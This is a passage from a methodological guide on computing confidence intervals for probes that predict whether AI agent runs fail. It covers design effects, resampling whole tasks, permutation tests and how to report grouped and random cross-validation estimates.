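How to resample for a confidence interval depends on how the probe will be used. A company that runs its agent on the same 500 problems every night will see new runs but no new tasks, so it should resample runs within each task. A monitor on live traffic will be used on new tasks, so its evaluator should resample whole tasks, keeping all the runs from each one. Resampling tasks also captures the variation between runs, because that variation affects each task's results.

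The division into folds is different because it plays no part in using the probe. Evaluators can average out its effect by repeating the cross-validation with more seeds, which takes more computing time.

### What ten runs of a task are worth

Runs of one task resemble each other, so 1,000 runs of 100 tasks hold less information than 1,000 runs of 1,000 tasks. For accuracy, a short formula shows how much less. Let ρ be the intraclass correlation, which here is the correlation between two runs of the same task in whether the probe classifies them correctly. If every task has m runs, and correctness has variance σ² across runs, the average over one task's runs has variance

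(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The 1 comes from each run's own variance and the (m − 1)ρ from its correlation with the other runs of the task. If the runs were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The factor by which the correlation raises it is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten runs per task and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 1,000 runs from 100 tasks provide about as much information as 1,000/5.5 = 182 independent runs. Suppose the probe's accuracy is 0.80. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.013 and a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.82. The correct standard error is 0.030, which gives an interval of 0.74 to 0.86.

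Collecting more runs of the same tasks hardly helps. Twenty runs per task would raise the 182 to 190, and no number of runs could raise it above 100/ρ = 200. Doubling the number of tasks instead would raise it to 364. Uneven numbers of runs make matters worse. If half of the 100 tasks had two runs and the other half 18, the total would still be 1,000 runs, but they would be worth only about 115 independent ones. (In the formula, m becomes the average number of runs per task with each task weighted by its runs, which is 16.4 here.)

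The within-task correlation depends on the probe's errors, so the two estimates from one dataset can have different design effects. In the earlier example with 100 easy and hard tasks, the fingerprint probe under random folds is right about 90% of the time on every task. Its correctness is almost uncorrelated within tasks, and the standard error is about 0.01. Under task-grouped folds, the probe in effect makes one guess per task, so it is right on either about nine of a task's ten runs or only about one. The correlation is 0.64 and the standard error is 0.041. The random split therefore overestimates accuracy on new tasks and gives an interval about a quarter as wide.

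AUROC compares pairs of runs, so the formula is only a rough guide to its precision, but the number of tasks matters in the same way. Bulut computed intervals clustered by problem for the scorer that uses the success rate of a problem's other solutions. For 192,315 solutions to 91,573 mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.873, with an interval of 0.870 to 0.876. For 16,384 attempts at only 64 questions from GPQA-diamond, a science benchmark, the AUROC was 0.917, with an interval of 0.875 to 0.938, about ten times as wide. The smaller number of attempts alone would make the interval only 3.4 times as wide.

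### Why the spread over folds is a poor standard error

Many evaluators compute an interval from the folds alone by dividing the standard deviation of the five AUROCs by √5 and multiplying by 1.96. This would be roughly right for a large number of independent measurements, but there are only five AUROCs and they are not independent. Any two probes share three-quarters of their training data, and the runs that test one probe help train the other four.

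Roth cites a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no estimator of the variance of cross-validation is unbiased for every distribution of data, and 2024 simulations by Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani showing that standard intervals can miss the true value two to three times as often as they should. For a 95% interval, that means missing it 10 to 15% of the time.

Roth then measured the coverage on real tabular datasets. For each one, he set aside half of the rows, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and checked whether the 95% interval contained the AUROC on the rows set aside. Averaged over logistic regression, random forests and decision trees, the usual interval did so for only 55% of datasets. Replacing 1.96 with the larger value appropriate for five measurements, 2.776, raised this to 70.4%. A second experiment, with three repetitions of cross-validation per dataset, compared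 more methods:

| Interval | Coverage, logistic regression | Coverage, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Usual interval from the folds | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| With the larger multiplier | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| With a correction for overlapping training sets | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Cross-validation rerun on bootstrap samples | 66.9% | 22.4% |
| Standard deviation over folds, without dividing by the square root | 87.4% | 86.5% |

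These percentages probably make the intervals look worse than they are, because the AUROC on the held-out half has about as much sampling error as the cross-validated one. The difference between two equally noisy figures has a standard deviation √2 times that of either, so even a perfect 95% interval would contain the held-out AUROC only about 83% of the time. Judged against 83%, the usual interval is still much too narrow, but the widest one in the table may be wide enough.

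Roth's experiment treats the rows as independent. When each task has repeated runs, the spread over random folds has the further defect that the folds share most of their tasks. If 100 tasks have ten runs each, each of the five test folds contains runs from about 89 tasks. The five AUROCs can therefore agree closely even if the result would be very different on other tasks. Task-grouped folds contain different tasks, so their spread reflects some of this variation, but a standard deviation computed from five values is typically off by about a third.

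### The task bootstrap with fixed predictions

The task bootstrap imitates drawing a new set of tasks by resampling the existing ones. In its simplest form, it reuses the out-of-fold predictions and trains no new probes:

1. Save the task, outcome and out-of-fold score of every run.
2. If there are T tasks, draw T of them at random with replacement. Some will come up more than once and others not at all.
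3. Take all the runs of each drawn task, as many times as the task came up.
4. Compute the AUROC on these runs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 2,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the standard error, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles form a 95% interval.

For the average over folds, step 4 computes an AUROC in each fold and averages the results. For within-task AUROC, a task that came up twice should get twice its usual weight. If the code merges the two copies into one task with 20 runs, the number of pairs of one failed and one successful run quadruples, and so does the task's weight.

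The resampling unit should be at least as broad as the unit the claim is about. For a claim about new repositories, the evaluator should hold out and resample repositories. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues resample combinations of model and task, which is the same as resampling tasks when a single model produced all the runs. But their ten-domain collection has 2,269 combinations of 17 models and only 134 tasks. There, the classifier that uses a task's domain and difficulty tier scores 0.134 higher than the one that reads the run, with an interval of 0.120 to 0.148. That interval is probably too narrow for a claim about new tasks, because 17 models' attempts at one task are not 17 independent tasks. In the worst case, it should be about four times as wide, roughly 0.08 to 0.19, which would still exclude zero. They resample models instead when analyzing how predictability changes with a model's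 capability, since that claim is about models.

### Refitting the probe in every resample

Fixed predictions leave out part of the uncertainty. A different set of tasks would also have trained a different probe, perhaps a better or worse one. To include this, the evaluator has to repeat the whole procedure on each resample:

1. Draw T tasks with replacement, as before.
2. Assign the distinct tasks to folds, and put every copy of a task in the same fold as the original.
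3. Run the full cross-validation, including the inner choice of layer and penalty, and compute the AUROC.
4. Repeat a few hundred times and take the standard deviation as the standard error.

All copies of a task must stay in the same fold in step 2. If they counted as separate tasks, about 55% of the tasks in a test fold would have an identical copy in the training folds, and the bootstrap would bring back the leakage that grouped folds remove. In the refits for the random-split estimate, all copies of a run should stay in the same fold, but different runs of a task may still go to different folds.

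The same mistake may explain the lowest coverage in the table, 22.4% for decision trees. Rerunning cross-validation on a bootstrap sample of rows, without keeping copies of a row in the same fold, puts many duplicates on both sides of the split. Decision trees gained most from such duplicates at the 10% and 30% rates in Roth's experiments, so their intervals would lie too high. Roth instead attributes the low coverage to the instability of trees.

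Refitting also usually lowers the AUROC. A resample of 100 tasks contains only about 63 distinct ones, so each probe trains on about 51 distinct tasks instead of 80. On the invented learning curve used earlier, this would lower AUROC by about 0.02. The percentiles of the refitted results would therefore be too low, so it is safer to use only the standard deviation of those results and centre the interval on the original estimate.

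The compute needed for refitting depends on how many settings the evaluator tries. The nested search over 49 layers described earlier needs 4,905 fits, so 200 resamples would need nearly a million. With a fixed layer and penalty, the 200 resamples need only 1,000 fits. When refitting takes too much compute, the evaluator can use fixed predictions and state that the interval doesn't account for retraining.

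### Seed intervals and task intervals

Some papers report an interval over repeated random divisions of the same data, which readers can easily mistake for an interval over tasks. Zhao reports both and distinguishes them clearly. In the tau-bench collection, four models attempted each of 165 tasks once. Adding the dependency features raised AUROC by 0.046 with random folds. The gain was positive for all five random seeds, and the interval over seeds excluded zero. When the baseline also included a flexible curve in run length, the gain was 0.047, with a seed interval of 0.037 to 0.057.

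Zhao also resampled the tasks 2,000 times, using fixed out-of-fold predictions from random folds. The 95% interval for the 0.046 gain was −0.005 to +0.100, about five times as wide as that seed interval. The five seeds all use the same 165 tasks, so if the extra features happen to suit these tasks, they will help however the data are divided into folds. Going from five seeds to 50 would add no tasks, but it would shrink the seed interval to less than a quarter of its width.

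The two kinds of interval can also lead to different conclusions about whether the extra features make prediction worse. On SWE-Gym, adding them to a baseline that includes two nonlinear functions of run length changes AUROC by −0.006. The seed interval, −0.011 to −0.002, suggests that they make prediction slightly worse, but the task interval, −0.024 to +0.021, is consistent with either a decrease or an increase.

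Resampling tasks does not correct an estimate that is too high. The interval from −0.005 to +0.100 is for the gain under random folds, including whatever leakage contributed to it. For the baseline with the two nonlinear functions of run length, the gain under task-grouped folds is 0.028, and the interval from resampling tasks is −0.022 to +0.084. An evaluator therefore needs to group the folds by task so that the interval is centred correctly, and to resample tasks so that it is wide enough.

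### When there are few tasks

The bootstrap is unreliable when there are few tasks to resample. If results are normally distributed across tasks, a nominal 95% percentile interval for their simple average would contain the true value about 93% of the time with 20 tasks, but only about 85% with five. It would contain the true value even less often if a few unusual tasks dominated the results.

The relevant sample size for a task interval is the number of tasks that can affect the result. In Zhao's SWE-agent collection, only five tasks have a successful run, so every comparison of a failed and a successful run involves one of those five. Zhao gives no task interval for this collection, which is better than printing one that looks like the others in the table. With so few tasks, the evaluator can list each task's result so that readers can see whether one task accounts for the average.

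An evaluator comparing two probes on a handful of tasks can use an exact sign-flip test instead of the bootstrap. The evaluator first computes the difference in accuracy between the probes on each task. If neither probe is better, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the evaluator lists every combination of signs and computes the average difference for each. The one-sided p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as large as the observed one. Jahan and colleagues use this test to check whether a fault they injected into a transformer changes its performance. They train clean and faulty versions with the same five random seeds and compare each pair. Five differences have 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or about 0.031.

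With four tasks, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.0625, so no result can be significant at the 5% level. A two-sided test needs at least six tasks to reach that level. The differences should come from separate tasks, because five folds of the same cross-validation have overlapping training data.

### Testing for a signal within tasks

To find out whether a probe ranks runs of the same task better than chance, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use a permutation test:

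1. Compute within-task AUROC from the out-of-fold scores.
2. Within each task, shuffle the outcomes among its runs, so that the task keeps its numbers of failures and successes.
3. Recompute within-task AUROC, and repeat thousands of times.
4. The p-value is the share of shuffles whose AUROC is at least as far from 0.5 as the observed one, counting the observed result as one of the shuffles.

The shuffles leave each task's difficulty unchanged, so difficulty cannot produce a significant result. Shuffling outcomes across the whole dataset would test a different hypothesis and treat the runs as independent.

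A p-value from B shuffles cannot be smaller than 1/(B + 1), which matters when correcting for several tests. Zhao compared the real dependency features with randomly rewired versions on six collections and corrected for six tests, so the smallest p-value had to be below 0.05/6 = 0.0083. With 25 rewired versions, the lowest possible value was 1/26 = 0.038. The paper acknowledges that only tau-bench, for which Zhao used 200 versions, could have passed.

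When the scores have no ties, a formula gives the standard deviation of the shuffled AUROCs without any shuffling. For tasks with P_t failed and N_t successful runs, it is

√( Σ P_t N_t (P_t + N_t + 1) / 12 ) / Σ P_t N_t.

For the two Django tasks, both products P_t N_t are 9, so the standard deviation is √16.5 / 18 = 0.23. A probe would need a within-task AUROC of about 0.94 to be distinguishable from chance on them. With 142 such tasks, the standard deviation would be 0.027. If each of the 142 tasks had five failures in ten runs, it would be 0.016. The formula uses only the outcomes, so an evaluator can check whether a dataset has enough mixed tasks before extracting any hidden states.

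### The smallest effect a study could detect

A result near 0.5 means little without knowing how large a signal the study could have found. A common standard is an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. The true AUROC must then lie 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from 0.5. The 1.96 is the distance needed for significance, and the extra 0.84 lets 80% of repeated studies exceed it. For the 142 mixed tasks of Laguna-XS.2, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues put the standard error at 0.0193, which gives

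0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 = 0.554.

The limit of about 0.55 mentioned earlier comes from this. An interval leads to much the same conclusion, since it would run from 0.475 to 0.551 for a probe at the study's average of 0.513. Detecting a true value of 0.53 with the same reliability would take a standard error of 0.0107, which requires about 460 mixed tasks. In this collection, 203 of 500 tasks are mixed, so at that rate it would take more than 1,100 tasks to get 460 mixed ones.

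The upper limit also depends on how the average weights the tasks. In Bulut's reconstruction of a published probe, the upper limit for within-problem AUROC was 0.527 when Bulut weighted problems by their number of failures and 0.562 when weighting by pairs. Researchers who report an upper bound on the signal should therefore state the weighting.

### An interval for the gap

Readers may try to judge the difference between the random and grouped estimates by checking whether their intervals overlap. This ignores that both estimates come from the same tasks. A set of tasks that happens to be easy to predict may raise both, in which case the difference varies less than it would for two separate datasets. If s_r and s_g are the standard errors of the two estimates and c is the correlation between their errors, the standard error of the gap is

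√( s_r² + s_g² − 2 c s_r s_g ).

Take an invented case in which the random split gives an AUROC of 0.88 with a standard error of 0.02, the grouped split gives 0.71 with a standard error of 0.03, and c is 0.5. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.0004 + 0.0009 − 0.0006) = 0.026,

so the gap is 0.17 with a 95% interval of 0.118 to 0.222. Treating the estimates as independent would give a wider interval, 0.099 to 0.241.

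Both intervals exclude zero here, but pairing can change the conclusion when the gap is smaller. If the random estimate were 0.78 and everything else stayed the same, the separate intervals would overlap, at 0.74 to 0.82 for the random split and 0.65 to 0.77 for the grouped split. The paired interval for the gap of 0.07 would be 0.02 to 0.12, so the random estimate would still be clearly higher.

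In practice, nobody needs to know c. The evaluator computes both AUROCs on the same resampled tasks and subtracts:

```
for b in 1 to 2000:
    drawn = T tasks drawn with replacement
    runs  = all runs of the drawn tasks, with repeats
    r = AUROC of the random-split scores on runs
    g = AUROC of the grouped scores on runs
    gap[b] = r - g

interval = 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of gap
```

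This works even if the errors are uncorrelated, as they may be when the random-split probe mostly detects which task an example comes from and the grouped probe performs close to chance. Both sets of scores should be averaged over the same number of seeds, since an unlucky split in either set would otherwise shift the gap.

The method works for any two figures computed from the same runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use shared resamples to compare predictors and also give an interval for the difference between pooled and within-task AUROC. For Laguna-XS.2, the difference is 0.107, with a 90% interval of 0.046 to 0.165. A 95% interval would be about a fifth wider and would still exclude zero.

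### Reading the gap

A gap near zero can mean that leakage is small or that the study was too small to measure it. A gap of 0.01 with an interval of −0.05 to 0.07 is compatible with random splits overstating accuracy by 0.07. To claim that the gap is negligible, an evaluator should decide beforehand what counts as negligible, say 0.03 in either direction, and check that the whole interval lies within those limits. With the standard error from the invented case, even a measured gap of zero would need about 300 tasks to support this claim, because with 100 tasks the interval would extend 0.05 on each side.

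Even if the gap between the two estimates is zero with a narrow confidence interval, the within-task AUROC may still be 0.5, because a probe may predict task difficulty equally well on familiar and new tasks.

A clearly negative gap usually comes from tasks with balanced outcomes, as in Yen's paired prompts. The evaluator should check the fold assignments and whether outcomes are balanced within each task. The grouped estimate is still an estimate of accuracy on new tasks, and the negative gap is not evidence that the probe is free of leakage. If the gap's confidence interval includes zero, the negative sign may be due to chance.

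When every task has one run, the gap cannot be used to detect task-identity leakage. The right entry in a results table is "not applicable", because a zero would suggest that the probe had passed a test. Zhao marks SWE-Gym and tau2-bench this way in a chart of robustness checks. Within-task AUROC cannot be computed either, and resampling tasks is the same as resampling runs. If the tasks share templates or repositories, the evaluator can still compare random folds with folds grouped by template or repository.

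### What to report

If a paper makes a claim about new tasks, it should report the grouped estimate first, then the random estimate and the gap between them. If the claim is about new runs of known tasks, the random estimate should come first, with an interval computed by resampling runs within tasks. In both cases, readers need the numbers of tasks, runs and mixed tasks to judge how well the data can support the claim.

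Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues recommend reporting within-task AUROC next to the pooled figure, along with the difference between them and the share of pairs that come from the same task. It is also useful to add a row for a question-only baseline on the same grouped folds, especially if the probe is meant to detect something that happens during a run.

The following table continues the invented case, in which one model makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. The number of mixed tasks and the within-task result are also invented.

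| Item | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on new tasks, task-grouped folds | 0.71 | 0.65 to 0.77 |
| AUROC with random folds | 0.88 | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| Gap, random minus grouped | 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.22 |
| Within-task AUROC, task-grouped folds | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
| Tasks | 100 | – |
| Runs | 1,000 | – |
| Mixed tasks | 62 | – |
| Grouping unit | Task | – |
| Resampling unit | Task | – |

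The accompanying paragraph could read:

> On tasks absent from its training data, the probe had an AUROC of 0.71 (95% interval 0.65 to 0.77). Random folds gave 0.88 (0.84 to 0.92) on the same runs, an overstatement of 0.17 (0.12 to 0.22). Of the 100 tasks, with ten runs each, 62 had both failed and successful runs. Within those tasks, the AUROC was 0.54 (0.48 to 0.60), so the results do not establish that the probe can predict which runs of a task will fail. Both sets of folds have similar shares of failed runs, and each estimate is an average over ten random divisions. All intervals come from 2,000 resamples of whole tasks with fixed out-of-fold predictions, so they omit the variation from retraining the probe.
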